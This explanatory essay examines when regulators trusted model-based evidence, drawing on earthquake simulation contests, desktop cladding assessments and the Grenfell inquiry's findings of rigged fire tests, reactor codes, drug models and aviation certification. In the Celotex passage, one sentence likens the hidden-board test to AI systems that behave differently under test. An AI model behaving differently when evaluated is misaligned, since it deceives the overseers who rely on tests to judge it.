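In a blind-prediction contest, the organisers build a structure in a laboratory, give teams of engineers its properties and the planned shaking, and collect their forecasts of the damage before the test. Paret, Freeman and Shuck (2017) use two such contests in *Performance-Based Design Procedures* to argue that engineers trust their simulations too much.

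The first contest, in 2007, used a full-size four-storey steel building at the E-Defense laboratory in Japan, with shaking based on a recording of the 1995 Kobe earthquake. Forty-seven teams entered, 30 of researchers and 17 of practising engineers. The organisers discarded almost 13% of the results for some quantities as obviously wrong. Even after that, the root-mean-square figures for storey drift ranged from 0.192 to 4.39, about a 23-fold difference, with a mean of 1.36.

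In 2010 the Pacific Earthquake Engineering Research Center ran a prediction contest on a much simpler structure, a single full-size concrete bridge column. The center shook the column with six ground motions in succession. Forty-one teams from fourteen countries entered, using twelve analysis programs. They tended to predict too little displacement and too much acceleration. They also underestimated how far the column would lean after the shaking stopped, by more than 40% on average for most of the motions.

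The bias in the second contest is more worrying than the spread in the first. An independent reviewer has a good chance of noticing a forecast far from everyone else's, but may miss an error that most of the profession shares. Designers also know less than the contestants did, because they have to guess the ground motion and rely on builders to follow the drawings. However, the contestants' models did not have to pass a design review, and a forecast can get the exact movement wrong and still correctly predict that a building will stand.

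Paret and colleagues describe a more troubling case from practice, in which several expert teams simulated an unfinished concrete tower in Las Vegas that had defective reinforcement. The teams used essentially the same geometry and material strengths, and the published guidelines supported their methods, but their predictions ranged from modest damage to total collapse. The experts represented different parties in a dispute, which may explain some of the disagreement, but the guidelines also left them a lot of room to choose an answer.

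### Buildings that have not met their earthquake

The main objection was that no strong earthquake had tested the method. When Paret and colleagues presented their paper in January 2017, they knew of no building designed this way that had been through its design-level earthquake. They also cited studies in which engineers had struggled to reproduce the damage earlier earthquakes did to ordinary buildings, even with recordings of the shaking. For one hotel in Van Nuys, the calculations came close only after engineers used the recorded motion to correct their model, which had left out the stiffness of the stucco walls and part of the concrete floors.

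The choice of ground motions is uncertain too. In September 2010 an earthquake in New Zealand produced roughly the design-level shaking in central Christchurch, and five months later a second earthquake produced shaking far above that level. Both occurred on previously unknown faults.

Defenders of performance-based design reasonably reply that their models use data from cyclic tests of real components, that the acceptance limits leave a margin for error, and that independent engineers review the work. The prescriptive rules are not a proven alternative either. The connection that cracked at Northridge was the code's standard detail, and following the code does not guarantee any particular level of performance.

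This reply justifies using simulation, but it does not show that the calculated collapse probabilities are accurate. Component tests cannot reveal every way the parts of a tower affect one another, and a margin chosen for moderate errors may be too small if the model omits a wall. In July 2019 the Ridgecrest earthquakes shook the newer towers in Los Angeles, but from about 200 kilometres away and far below the design level. The towers' survival is weak evidence of their safety, since good performance in moderate earthquakes had also misled engineers before Northridge.

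### When reviewers see only a summary

Much therefore depends on the quality of the review. *In Name Only* (Searer, Paret and Freeman, 2008) describes several reviews that went wrong. In one, an owner wanted to add four storeys to an eight-storey concrete building from the early 1970s. The engineer claimed that simulation showed the whole building would meet the current code without strengthening. But the model left out 17-inch-thick reinforced walls that enclosed the lower part of the columns. Such walls leave only a short length of column free to bend, which makes the column prone to sudden failure.

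The owner paid for the review, and the owner's engineer directed it. The reviewers received summaries of the analysis instead of the model. They approved the project without noticing the missing walls or the inadequate column reinforcement shown on the original drawings. A third party who paid for a separate study exposed the problems.

In another case, an engineer showed a building official an animated computer model on a laptop and called the design performance-based, and the official granted a permit. Reviewers later found that the design lacked much of the reinforcement detailing it needed to survive a major earthquake. The engineer refused to hand over the model and said the design was too sophisticated to check by hand, but the reviewers were able to check it with a spreadsheet.

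Searer and colleagues work for a firm that investigates troubled projects, so their cases are probably worse than average and don't show how often reviews fail. They accept that the method can justify departures from the code when engineers use it correctly. Their proposed reforms cover reviewers' independence, who pays them, and their access to computer models. Access alone would have made the missing walls much easier to find, just as running the diclofenac model let FDA staff find faulty assumptions that the company had left in place.

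## Desktop fire assessments and the Grenfell Tower fire

Before 2017, English building control bodies, which check building work against the regulations, often accepted a written opinion that an untested wall would pass a fire test. These opinions, called desktop studies or "assessments in lieu of test", contained no model for a reviewer to run. The practice came under scrutiny after 14 June 2017, when fire spread over the outside of Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in west London, and killed 72 people.

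### Four routes to approval

The Building Regulations required external walls to "adequately resist the spread of fire". Government guidance, Approved Document B, explained how to achieve this on buildings with a floor more than 18 metres up, where firefighters struggle to reach a fire from the street. The Building Control Alliance's *Use of Combustible Cladding Materials on Buildings Exceeding 18m in Height* (2015), an advisory note, listed four routes:

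- use materials of "limited combustibility" for every significant part of the wall;
- show that the complete wall had met set criteria in a large-scale fire test;
- submit a desktop study by a fire specialist;
- submit a fire engineer's analysis of the whole building.

The first route relied on small tests of each material. In one, a laboratory puts a cylinder 45 millimetres wide into a furnace at 750°C and checks for flames or a rise in temperature. In *A Critical Appraisal of the UK's Regulatory Regime for Combustible Façades*, Schulz, Kent and colleagues (2020) consider such tests robust because any material that could burn in a real fire will fail them.

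The guidance set a weaker standard, Class 0, for the outer surface. Aluminium composite material (ACM), which has a core between two thin sheets of aluminium, could achieve Class 0 even if the core was polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily. The metal face does not burn, and the melting plastic may drip away from the test flame. The Alliance warned in its note that a rating for how flame spreads across a surface does not show whether the material is combustible.

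Designers could use combustible materials if the whole wall performed well in the large-scale test, British Standard BS 8414. The sponsor builds the wall on an L-shaped rig at least 8 metres tall, above a chamber of burning timber that represents a room on fire. Timing starts when a sensor 2.5 metres above the chamber has warmed by 200°C. The laboratory puts out the fire after 30 minutes and watches the wall for another 30 minutes.

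A separate document, BR 135, sets the pass criteria for BS 8414. The wall fails if flames pass the top of the rig, or if any sensor 5 metres above the chamber stays more than 600°C above its starting temperature for at least 30 seconds in the first 15 minutes. Inside Housing's *How the products used in Grenfell Tower's cladding system were tested* explains that a pass applied only to the exact wall tested, including the type of rivet and the gaps between panels.

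### How a desktop study worked

Approved Document B accepted walls that met the BR 135 criteria "using full scale test data". Schulz and colleagues point out that this wording did not require the data to come from a test of the same wall. According to the Alliance's note, a "suitably qualified fire specialist" could therefore give an opinion on an untested wall, citing tests by an accredited laboratory. The note did not define "suitably qualified".

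The assessor usually had results for walls that shared some parts with the proposed one. Suppose that an ACM panel with a fire-retardant core had passed with stone wool behind it, and that plastic foam had passed behind a panel with an almost incombustible core. An assessor might conclude that the fire-retardant panel and the foam would pass together. When the government tested all three combinations in 2017, the first two passed, but the fire-retardant panel with foam behind it failed. The almost incombustible panel had probably protected the foam, and the stone wool had added no fuel to the fire in the fire-retardant panel.

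Small changes in geometry can also affect how far flames spread. According to the Alliance's note, flames inside a cavity can stretch to ten times their normal length. Schulz and colleagues cite experiments with polyurethane foam and gypsum board in which flames spread only a metre or two in a 25-millimetre cavity but through the whole test wall in a 40-millimetre one.

A validated calculation can, in principle, account for such changes. A reactor cooling code contains equations that a reviewer can run with different inputs, and engineers can compare its predictions with experiments. A desktop study had no equation linking the parts of the wall to the temperature 5 metres above the fire. The assessor did not have to state an uncertainty, and nobody routinely compared assessors' opinions with later tests of the same walls.

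The evidence was also selective, because sponsors did not have to publish failed tests. Inside Housing's *Kingspan used BRE report on failed test* describes how the insulation manufacturer Kingspan used a failed test to support 29 desktop studies, none of which mentioned the failure. The Building Research Establishment (BRE), a former government laboratory that had been privatised, had not stopped the test, although the rules required it to. It then wrote a report, which it did not usually do after a failure. In testimony quoted by Construction Management's *Grenfell*, a witness said it would be difficult to write "criteria not met" in such a report, since BS 8414 has no criteria.

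Some approvals did not require a desktop study. NHBC, a large home-warranty and building control company, first issued *Acceptability of common wall constructions* (2017) in July 2016. It listed walls that NHBC would accept without a desktop study, including ACM panels with a European fire rating of at least Class B in front of any of three brands of plastic foam. NHBC based the list partly on earlier desktop studies, so some of its evidence was inferred. The list excluded polyethylene-cored panels that fell below Class B. But Schulz and colleagues report that one polyethylene-cored product had a Class B certificate until after the Grenfell fire, when other laboratories rated it only C or D.

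### What happened at Grenfell Tower

No desktop study justified the wall at Grenfell Tower. In its *Module 2 oral submission* (2020) to the public inquiry, Kingspan said that the designers had followed none of the four routes. Kingspan had an interest in blaming the designers, since the tower contained a small amount of its insulation, but the evidence supports its account. The main insulation, Celotex RS5000, was a combustible foam, which ruled out the first route. Nobody had tested the complete wall. Celotex had a large-scale test from 2014 and some desktop assessments, but Lane, the inquiry's fire-engineering expert, found in *Appendix E* of her report that none of these applied to the wall as built.

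No one carried out a full fire-engineering analysis either. The consultants Exova had written that the refurbishment would not make external fire spread worse and that they would confirm this in a later version of their report, but they never did. Their statement was weaker than a desktop study because it cited no wall tests. The local council's building control department approved the work anyway.

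The inquiry concluded in 2019 that the walls had not complied with the regulations. It found that the polyethylene core of the ACM panels was the main reason the fire spread so rapidly, and that the foam insulation had contributed.

### The government's seven tests

In July and August 2017, the government had the BRE test seven walls to BS 8414. They combined three kinds of ACM core with three kinds of insulation, two of them plastic foams. The housing ministry's results, in MHCLG's *Government Building Safety Programme* (2018), include the number of tall buildings in England known to have each combination:

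| Core of the ACM panel | Polyisocyanurate (PIR) foam | Phenolic foam | Stone wool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified polyethylene | Failed (81 buildings) | Not tested | Failed (107) |
| Fire-retardant polyethylene | Failed (8) | Failed (21) | Passed (12) |
| Limited combustibility | Passed (0) | Not tested | Passed (0) |

Another 49 buildings had panels of the first two kinds but unknown insulation, and the ministry assumed they would fail. In total, 266 of the 278 buildings had walls unlikely to meet the guidance. The count later grew as the government found more buildings. According to *Building Safety Remediation* (2025), owners had finished replacing the cladding on 464 of 511 buildings by the end of September 2025, and work had not started on 13.

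The first row is the most important, because polyethylene panels failed even with insulation that does not burn. After the phenolic foam wall in the second row failed, the government's expert panel advised that no combination of fire-retardant panels and rigid foam was likely to pass. Manufacturers then tested two other designs with the same kinds of panel and foam, and both passed. MHCLG attributed the difference to the design and fixing of the walls. The experts' advice was sensibly cautious for owners of occupied buildings, but it extrapolated from only two tests.

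Schulz and colleagues argue that the walls in the government's tests were easier to protect from fire than real ones. A 5-millimetre-thick aluminium frame shielded the edge of the cavity above the fire, where a real window would have a much flimsier surround. Each wall also had three vertical fire barriers across its 4-metre width, although the guidance allowed up to 20 metres between barriers. If this criticism is right, a failure in these tests is strong evidence that a wall is unsafe, but a pass is weaker evidence that it is safe.

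They also found that the temperature 5 metres up rose about twice as fast on one of the BRE's two rigs as on the other, and suspected that a difference in ventilation was the cause. The data are not enough to confirm this, because all three stone wool walls were tested on the rig that heated faster and all four foam walls on the other. If they were right, the foam walls faced a gentler fire at the start.

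### A direct test that a sponsor could shape

BS 8414 gives a test sponsor a lot of freedom. Schulz and colleagues calculate that timber within the permitted size, density and moisture could release from 4,529 to 9,169 megajoules, so the choice of wood alone could halve the heat released. The standard does not specify where in the cavity to put the barriers, and a barrier just below a sensor keeps it cool. A 1994 prototype of the test had windows, measured the heat reaching the wall and set a limit of 400°C. The later standard dropped the windows and the heat measurement, and BR 135 allows a rise of 600°C, although most common plastics ignite below 500°C.

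A design also had to pass the test only once. If a design has a 20% chance of passing each time, a sponsor who runs five tests has a 67% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.8⁵). The sponsor can then publish that pass and keep the other results private.

### What the inquiry found about the manufacturers

The inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Martin Moore-Bick, published its final report in September 2024. One volume, the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024), covers Arconic, which made the tower's ACM panels. Fabricators could rivet the panels flat to a frame or fold them into "cassettes" that hung on hidden rails. In December 2004 a French laboratory tested both forms. The riveted form achieved Class B, but the cassettes, the form later used on Grenfell Tower, burned so fiercely that the laboratory stopped the test.

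In January 2008, Arconic nevertheless obtained a certificate for the product from the British Board of Agrément (BBA), a commercial certifier, without disclosing the cassette result. Arconic sent the certificate to Grenfell's cladding contractor in April 2014. The inquiry concluded that, from 2005 until after the fire, Arconic had deliberately concealed the danger of the cassettes.

Arconic had also relied on tests of other products. Its British sales representative warned senior staff in July 2006 that the company had been giving customers certificates that did not apply to the panels they bought. An Arconic manager later claimed that a 1997 test was relevant, although the panel tested had a different core and coating. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry rejected the claim. Three Arconic witnesses refused to testify, citing a French law on foreign legal proceedings, but the inquiry considered the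 company's documents clear enough to support its conclusions.

Celotex manipulated the test itself. A wall with its foam failed BS 8414 in early 2014. In May the company tested another wall, with fire-resisting magnesium oxide boards hidden at critical points, and it passed. The BRE's report did not mention the boards. Celotex then used the result to market the foam for tall buildings, although the wall it had tested differed from the one it described to customers. The inquiry called this a dishonest scheme and found that BRE staff had been complicit. AI systems that behave differently under test pose a similar problem, though Celotex's conduct was more deliberate.

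Celotex was following a competitor, Kingspan. Inside Housing reports that Celotex's market research had shown how Kingspan used one successful wall test to sell its K15 foam for many other walls. The inquiry found that Kingspan had done this knowingly from 2005. Kingspan changed the foam in 2006 but kept relying on the old test, even after walls with the new version performed disastrously in 2007 and 2008.

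Kingspan's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 closing statements* (2021) cite 14 successful BS 8414 tests and argue that new tests support its earlier safety claims. They also argue that the type of insulation made no material difference to the fire at Grenfell. The new passes may justify using K15 insulation in the walls tested, but they do not justify the earlier claim that it was suitable for tall buildings in general.

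*Grenfell Phase 2 Report*, a law firm summary by Sood and Lewis (2024), quotes the inquiry's finding of "systematic dishonesty" by manufacturers and suppliers. Several organisations share the blame, because they had the job of catching such conduct.

### What the inquiry found about the certifiers

The inquiry criticised the BRE for poor reporting, weak oversight and a lack of scientific rigour. It found that the BBA had failed to manage the conflict between attracting customers and judging their products strictly. Local Authority Building Control, an association of council inspectors, had certified K15 and RS5000 without taking basic care. NHBC had been unwilling to upset its customers by revealing how widely builders used combustible insulation. The UK Accreditation Service, which checks the certifiers, had relied too much on them to be candid.

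In 2001, a wall of ACM panels with polyethylene cores burned violently in a direct test that the government had commissioned. Officials did not publish the result or tighten the guidance. Desktop studies therefore only partly explain the use of combustible cladding on tall buildings, since accurate test results also existed but did not reach the people choosing the materials.

### Restricting inference and banning the materials

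After the fire, the government asked Judith Hackitt, an engineer, to review the building regulations. Her interim report in December 2017 recommended allowing desktop studies only when there was enough relevant test evidence and a competent assessor. The ministry then consulted on whether to restrict desktop studies or ban them completely. The architects' institute, RIBA (2018), wanted the external walls of buildings over 18 metres tall to be made of non-combustible materials. For lower buildings, it wanted to ban desktop studies and require full-scale tests of any untested cladding system that did not meet the minimum rules for materials.

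Many manufacturers and engineers made a reasonable case for keeping some extrapolation from test results. MHCLG's *Government Response to the Consultation on Amendments to Statutory Guidance on Assessments* (2018) records their argument that testing every combination of cladding, insulation and fixings would be too expensive. Ten panels, eight kinds of insulation, five barriers and four fixing systems would make 1,600 different walls. Fire-resistance furnaces also take specimens of at most about 3 by 3 metres, so a larger partition or glazed screen cannot be tested whole. One respondent sensibly accepted an assessment for a change of colour but not for a change of a main component.

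Of those who answered, 67% opposed prohibiting assessments for all products. Opinion was closer on walls tested to BS 8414, with 48% against a prohibition and 32% in favour. Many respondents sold or assessed the products, so the percentages are better evidence of the industry's preferences than of the reliability of assessments.

The government went further than Hackitt had recommended. From 21 December 2018 it banned combustible materials in the external walls of new blocks of flats, hospitals, care homes, student housing and boarding-school dormitories over 18 metres tall. For those buildings, designers could no longer use BS 8414 tests, or desktop studies based on them, to justify combustible walls. They had to return to the first route, using small, repeatable tests to show that each main material will hardly burn. This avoids the need to predict how combustible parts will interact, but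 it is only possible because non-combustible alternatives exist.

The ban applied to existing walls only if someone altered them or changed the building's use, and it did not cover offices or hotels. In December 2022, ministers extended it to hotels and banned ACM with a polyethylene core on new buildings of any height.

MHCLG still allowed assessments elsewhere, under stricter conditions. A test had to be clearly impractical, and assessors had to identify their test evidence. An accredited laboratory or a similarly qualified body had to carry out the assessment. If a product was too large for the furnace, the manufacturer first had to test a smaller version. The ministry also ruled out assessments for fire doors made of glass-reinforced plastic, and manufacturers withdrew doors that they could not show had met the test standard.

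For walls outside the ban, the British Standards Institution published BS 9414 in 2019. It sets rules for applying BS 8414 results to a wall that differs from the one tested. An assessor can no longer rely only on a general opinion about similar materials. But the standard depends on BS 8414, so it cannot correct an unrealistic window surround or an undisclosed board in the original test. The inquiry recommended caution in using BS 9414 and said it was no substitute for assessment by a qualified fire engineer.

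### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 the government accepted the inquiry's findings and promised to act on all 58 recommendations, though it accepted nine only in principle. It also proposed a safety requirement for all construction products, including the many not covered by a product standard, and closer supervision of testing and certification. In March 2025 it removed Class 0 from its guidance. In January 2026 it moved the Building Safety Regulator, created after the fire, from the Health and Safety Executive to a separate body as a step towards a single construction regulator.

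The inquiry had wanted the new regulator to assess products and issue the certificates itself, which would remove the commercial pressure on certifiers. The government declined because the regulator would then have to police its own decisions. Both arrangements have a conflict of interest, but the inquiry's proposals on disclosure would help under either one. Manufacturers would give the certifier a product's full testing history, and every certificate would include the test results behind it. Under those rules, the BBA would have seen the cassette test before it certified Arconic's panels.

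## What made model-based evidence credible

The credibility of a model-based argument depends heavily on what the model is used for and how far it extrapolates from the tests behind it. Test data and an established method are not enough. The assessors who passed untested cladding cited real fire tests, and the designers of Sleipner A used a kind of computer analysis that engineers rely on every day.

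### Replacing, extending and selecting tests

People often confuse three uses of models. A model can replace a test, so that the calculation is the only evidence on the outcome of concern. It can extend test results from the product, its parts or a smaller version to untested conditions. It can also be used to select which candidates or conditions to test next.

The effect of a model's error depends on the model's role. If the model replaces a test, its error directly affects the decision. If it extends a test, the error usually grows with the distance from the tested conditions, so a regulator can limit that distance, as the American steel standard does for beam depth. If it selects what to test, a later test can catch a dangerous candidate that the model missed. *Recent developments in using mechanistic cardiac modelling for drug safety evaluation* describes models that remove toxic molecules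 long before animal experiments. Those experiments can still catch toxic molecules that the models miss. Selection is riskier when tests are scarce. An aircraft manufacturer with only one wing to break will never test the worst loading condition if its analysis picks a different one.

A single decision can seem to fit two of these roles. When the FDA waives a dedicated heart-rhythm trial, the model only extends electrocardiogram data from earlier trials, though it can look as if it replaced the waived trial.

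| Case | Model's main role | Direct evidence behind it | Protection against its errors | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes simulator | Replaced animal trials and selected algorithms | Glucose flows in people without diabetes | Supervised human trials | Accepted for early testing only |
| Drug-exposure models | Mostly extended human trials | Blood levels and electrocardiograms | Label warnings, or a trial if in doubt | Accepted question by question |
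| Reactor cooling codes | Extended rig tests to full size | Heated rigs and a small reactor | Prescribed pessimism | Accepted, with less pessimism allowed from 1988 |
| Probabilistic risk assessment | Extended component records to whole plants | Failure records | Defence in depth | Narrowed in 1979, then widened |
| Structural design codes | Extended tests of members to whole structures | Tests of materials and members | Load and resistance factors | Accepted |
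| Earthquake design | Extended joint tests to larger beams and whole towers | Cyclic tests of joints | Acceptance limits and peer review | Standard joint withdrawn in 1994, tower simulation accepted |
| Desktop fire assessments | Extended fire tests to different walls | Large-scale tests of other walls | Little that was reliable | Restricted from 2018 |

In six of the seven cases, the model mainly extended direct tests. The exception is the diabetes simulator. Among the drug models, the diclofenac gel is also an exception because a simulation replaced the patient study, although the gel's maker still measured blood levels in volunteers.

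Some researchers want simulations to routinely replace human and animal trials. *In Silico Research Is Rewriting the Rules of Drug Development*, an opinion article, calls every unnecessary human or animal trial a moral failure and argues that simulation should be obligatory where a validated alternative exists. But validating a simulation of patients requires measurements from real ones. *An open source statistical web application for validation and analysis* more modestly claims that simulated trials can shorten and improve real ones, and partially replace them under appropriate conditions. This is closer to what regulators have accepted so far.

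Applying test results beyond the conditions tested does not guarantee safety either. The desktop assessments did this, as did the engineers who used welded joints on beams far deeper than any tested in the laboratory.

### Eight candidate conditions

The cases suggest eight conditions that might explain why some arguments held up. A condition looks necessary if the arguments that held up met it in some form and its absence helps explain a failure. Seven cases chosen for their interest cannot prove that a condition is necessary, so the last column is a judgement.

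| Condition | Best case for it | Case against it | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct tests of parts or scaled versions | Reactor cooling codes | Welded steel joints | Necessary but not sufficient |
| A well-understood mechanism | Diabetes simulator | Heart-rhythm modelling | Helpful |
| A narrow context of use | Risk assessment after 1979 | Structural design codes | Clear limits are necessary, a narrow scope is helpful |
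| Acceptance criteria fixed in advance | Heart-rhythm modelling | Diclofenac gel | Helpful |
| Margins or further protections | Reactor cooling codes | Sleipner A | Necessary where an error could kill |
| Reviewers able to run their own analysis | Diclofenac gel | Ordinary buildings | Necessary for complex models |
| Feedback from experience in use | Structural design codes | Reactor cooling codes | Helpful |
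| A regulator able to withdraw acceptance | Welded steel joints | Combustible cladding | Helpful |

### Tests and mechanisms

The NRC's *Review of Transient and Accident Analysis Methods* (2005), which guides the agency's reviewers, requires two kinds of test to support an accident code. Separate-effects tests isolate one process, such as heat transfer from a fuel rod to steam. Integral tests run several processes together to show that the code predicts how they interact. Cladding assessors often had only the equivalent of separate-effects tests, because nobody had burned the proposed panel and insulation together.

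The welded steel joints count against this condition because researchers had tested them for 25 years, though only on smaller beams. The NRC guidance also addresses this problem by requiring a scaling analysis and checks across the full range of accident conditions. Risk assessment meets the condition only in part, because analysts have failure records for pumps and valves but no integral test of a plant meltdown. This is a good reason to trust their ranking of weaknesses more than their estimate of total risk.

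Regulators can trust a model that doesn't represent the underlying mechanism. Knowledge of the mechanism clearly helped the diabetes simulator, whose builders had measured the separate flows of glucose. But heart-rhythm modelling fits a straight line through data and does not represent the heart. FDA reviewers trusted the line because they had seen the same pattern in hundreds of trials. A reliable pattern is enough for predictions inside the tested range, but knowing the mechanism becomes valuable for predictions outside it.

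A sound theory can still give false confidence. The NRC divides the equations in an accident code into two groups. The first group, the balances of mass, momentum and energy, is exact within its assumptions but has more unknowns than equations. The second group, called "closure relationships", supplies the missing equations, such as a formula for heat transfer, but these often hold over a much narrower range. A formula that covers only cooling by contact with a fluid will give wrong results once the metal is hot enough to lose much of its heat by radiation, even though the energy balance remains correct.

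Regulators have not settled how mechanistic a model must be. *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (Pathmanathan, 2024) explains that the FDA's guidance for device makers covers physics-based and mechanistic models but not standalone statistical ones. The FDA's M15 guidance for drugs covers both mechanistic and statistical models.

### The question and the pass mark

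Pathmanathan advises device makers to use models to answer specific questions, such as whether a device resists fatigue fracture under the worst radial loads the maker expects, rather than broad ones like "Is the device safe?" Measurements can help answer a specific question, and a reviewer can see what it leaves out. The NRC similarly narrowed its questions in 1979, after the Lewis review.

Structural codes have a much broader scope, since a few load factors govern most ordinary buildings. This works because each strength formula has stated limits and is supported by tests of many members. Clear limits therefore seem to matter more than a small scope. The welded joint had no effective limit on beam depth before 1994, but its replacements do. The NRC's guide to realistic cooling calculations goes further and describes the models it lists as acceptable "in a generic sense only", so each applicant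 still has to justify them for its own plant.

Setting the criteria in advance stops a developer from choosing them to fit the result, and it made the small heart-rhythm study more convincing. The FDA had no formal criteria for the diclofenac model, but its decision may still have been right because the comparison between two similar gels was robust and other measurements supported it.

A criterion set in advance can also be wrong. The AEC had to lower its first limit on cladding temperature after two years, and the NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014) proposed changing the criteria again because of new research. Device makers justify their plan before the study and the model's adequacy after it. After the study, Pathmanathan lets them argue that a model that missed its goals is still good enough. This is reasonable when the miss is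 irrelevant to the decision, but it removes some of the protection that advance criteria provide.

### When the model is wrong

Appendix K requires pessimistic assumptions to guard against errors in the cooling codes. For realistic codes, the NRC requires the combined uncertainty of the code and its application to be smaller than the design margin. Sleipner A shows the weakness of this rule. To apply it correctly, the designers would have needed to know that their calculated shear force might be nearly half the true value, and they would then have corrected the calculation. A margin protects against errors whose size can be roughly foreseen. For other errors, a separate protection is better, such as the hospital staff who could give sugar to a patient whose insulin algorithm had failed.

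Reviewers have found errors most reliably when they could work with the model themselves, as with the diclofenac gel. NRC staff run audit calculations of manufacturers' cooling models, according to an NRC account of its safety issues. In its guidance, the agency also asks for documents that a qualified engineer can follow without the code developer's help, and for tests of the exact version submitted, since even small changes can have unexpected effects. Comparing the code's predictions with every important measurement helps reveal errors that cancel out in a single result.

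An ordinary building needs none of this, because a checker can recalculate a beam by hand. A reviewer's own model does not guarantee independence, either. Dennis, Campbell and Helton (2018), in *Confirmatory Thermal-Hydraulic Analysis to Support Success Criteria in NRC’s PRA Models*, report that the success criteria in the NRC's plant risk models, such as which systems must work to prevent core damage, come largely from the industry's own risk models. An NRC analyst who ran such a model could repeat a plant owner's mistake without noticing.

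Experience in use gave structural codes their strongest support. But regulators accepted reactor cooling codes without experience of a severed main pipe, and engineers drew wrong conclusions from experience before the Northridge earthquake. A service record is evidence only about conditions that have occurred, and only if someone checks for damage.

The power to withdraw acceptance limits how many people depend on a bad model, though it does not make the model more accurate. The American code organisation used this power within months of the Northridge earthquake, whereas British officials left their cladding guidance unchanged for years after a failed test. Withdrawal does much less for products already in use. A drug's label can change in weeks, but hundreds of English buildings needed new walls.

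### Reasons that are not evidence

Regulators often had motives for accepting a model that were unrelated to its accuracy. The AEC rushed out its interim cooling criteria under political pressure, and supporters of desktop assessments objected to the cost of testing every wall.

One way to sort such reasons is to ask whether they would apply equally if the model were wrong. The tests would cost the same whether or not the assessors' opinions were accurate, so the cost is not evidence for those opinions. A regulator can legitimately accept weaker evidence because of cost, provided it treats that evidence as weaker by asking for a larger margin or a narrower use.

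A weak alternative test is different, because it affects how much information the regulator gives up by relying on a model. The animal trials of insulin algorithms and the patient trial of the diclofenac gel were both weak tests, so regulators lost little by replacing them. Reactors had no full-scale test to give up, so the AEC had to rely on a calculation, but the lack of a test did not make that calculation more credible.

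The lack of an alternative product also matters. If a safer design is available, regulators can require it, as ministers did after Grenfell, without resolving a difficult argument about the dangerous one.

### The objection that models cannot be validated

A more general objection is that nobody can validate a model of the natural world, whatever conditions it meets. *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) argues this using models of groundwater and buried nuclear waste. Such systems are "open", meaning the modeller never knows all the inputs and processes that affect the result. A model can match the measurements for the wrong reasons, since different sets of assumptions can produce the same output and two errors can cancel. Concluding that a model is true because its prediction came true is a fallacy,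 like concluding from a wet street that it has rained, when someone may have washed the street.

The practical evidence against relying on models is more troubling than the logical argument. Modellers commonly adjust a model to fit part of their data, test it on the rest, find a mismatch and adjust it again, so the test becomes part of the fitting. Oreskes and colleagues also cite a review of five groundwater forecasts that researchers later compared with events. None of the forecasts was accurate, typically because the modellers had misunderstood the system or had not anticipated changes in it.

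Part of the dispute is over what "validation" means. Rykiel (1996) found that some ecologists called it essential and others called it impossible. Oreskes and colleagues were criticizing definitions like the US Department of Energy's, which required a determination that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world". M15's standard is less demanding. It involves comparing the model with data and existing knowledge, and judging that both are adequate for the intended use.

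Oreskes and colleagues anticipated this reply, asking who decides that a regulation is adequate if a model need only be adequate for complying with it. The question matters for reactors because the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* sets its requirements for the "calculated cooling performance". A plant can therefore comply even if the limits are wrong. But experiments can test the limits, and the embrittlement tests at Oak Ridge helped to change them.

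The logical argument would also rule out direct tests as proof, since no number of successful tests can prove that a product is safe. Oreskes and colleagues accept that no general claim about nature is ever certain, but they allow that many and varied successful predictions make a model more probable. Regulators need to know how probable, and that depends on how open the system is. In a cooling experiment, engineers choose the pressure and the size of the break, attach instruments to the rods, and repeat the test on a larger rig. Nobody can do this for an aquifer over thousands of years. Engineers can test the joints but can't choose the earthquake, so forecasts of earthquake damage fall between these two cases.

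Giving up on checking models would be worse. In *Ohio v. EPA*, a case Oreskes and colleagues mention, a federal appeals court found the government liable because it had not tried to establish the reliability of a model used to set power plants' emission limits. Oreskes and colleagues recommend graded terms, such as "good" and "fair", in place of "validated". The FEMA procedure for new types of structure uses similar grades and requires a larger margin when the grade is lower.

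### Downer's argument from aviation

The sociologist John Downer accepts that some very reliable technology has earned its reputation, but denies that tests and calculations are the main reason. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) argues that no feasible test can show that an aircraft system fails at most once in a billion hours. Regulators instead test the parts and combine the results on paper, giving credit for duplicate systems. Each step relies on a judgement that the test resembles real flight closely enough. To certify an engine, for example, technicians fire freshly killed birds into it from a cannon, but experts still dispute how many birds to use, which type and at what speed. A spare engine also adds less safety than multiplying the failure probabilities suggests, because birds fly in flocks and can hit more than one engine at once.

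These uncertainties hardly matter for a modest claim, but they can undermine a claim about one failure in a billion hours. In *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer describes a "march of nines", in which each tenfold improvement in reliability requires engineers to anticipate events ten times rarer, which their tests are less and less likely to include. Airliners have flown enough hours to check the predictions made for them, and most have done about as well as predicted, even though this reasoning implies that the predictions should be unreliable.

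Downer's explanation is that new airliners differ little from old ones, so regulators can predict a new aircraft's reliability largely from the record of earlier models. Manufacturers have refined the same basic design for about seventy years, and they adopted electronic flight controls and composite materials only after military aircraft had used them for decades. Investigators study each crash and near miss, and the lessons still apply to the next model because the design stays much the same. After two Comet airliners broke up in the 1950s, investigators found that stress had cracked the corners of their rectangular windows, a weakness that pressure tests had not revealed. Airliners have had rounded windows ever since.

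Concorde is Downer's main evidence that credibility comes from the service record. It had a new wing shape, new alloys and twice the speed of other airliners, and it also went through a formal assessment. Only 14 entered service. They made about 50,000 flights, and one crashed in July 2000, a far worse rate than that of conventional jets. One crash is weak evidence but not worthless, because if Concorde's true rate had been one fatal crash per million flights, the chance of a crash in 50,000 flights would have been about 5%.

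Unlike aircraft, reactors are too few and too varied for regulators to learn much about some from the record of others. Downer concludes that the NRC must actually predict extreme reliability from tests and models, which aviation regulators only appear to do. He therefore wants governments to plan for meltdowns instead of treating them as too unlikely to consider.

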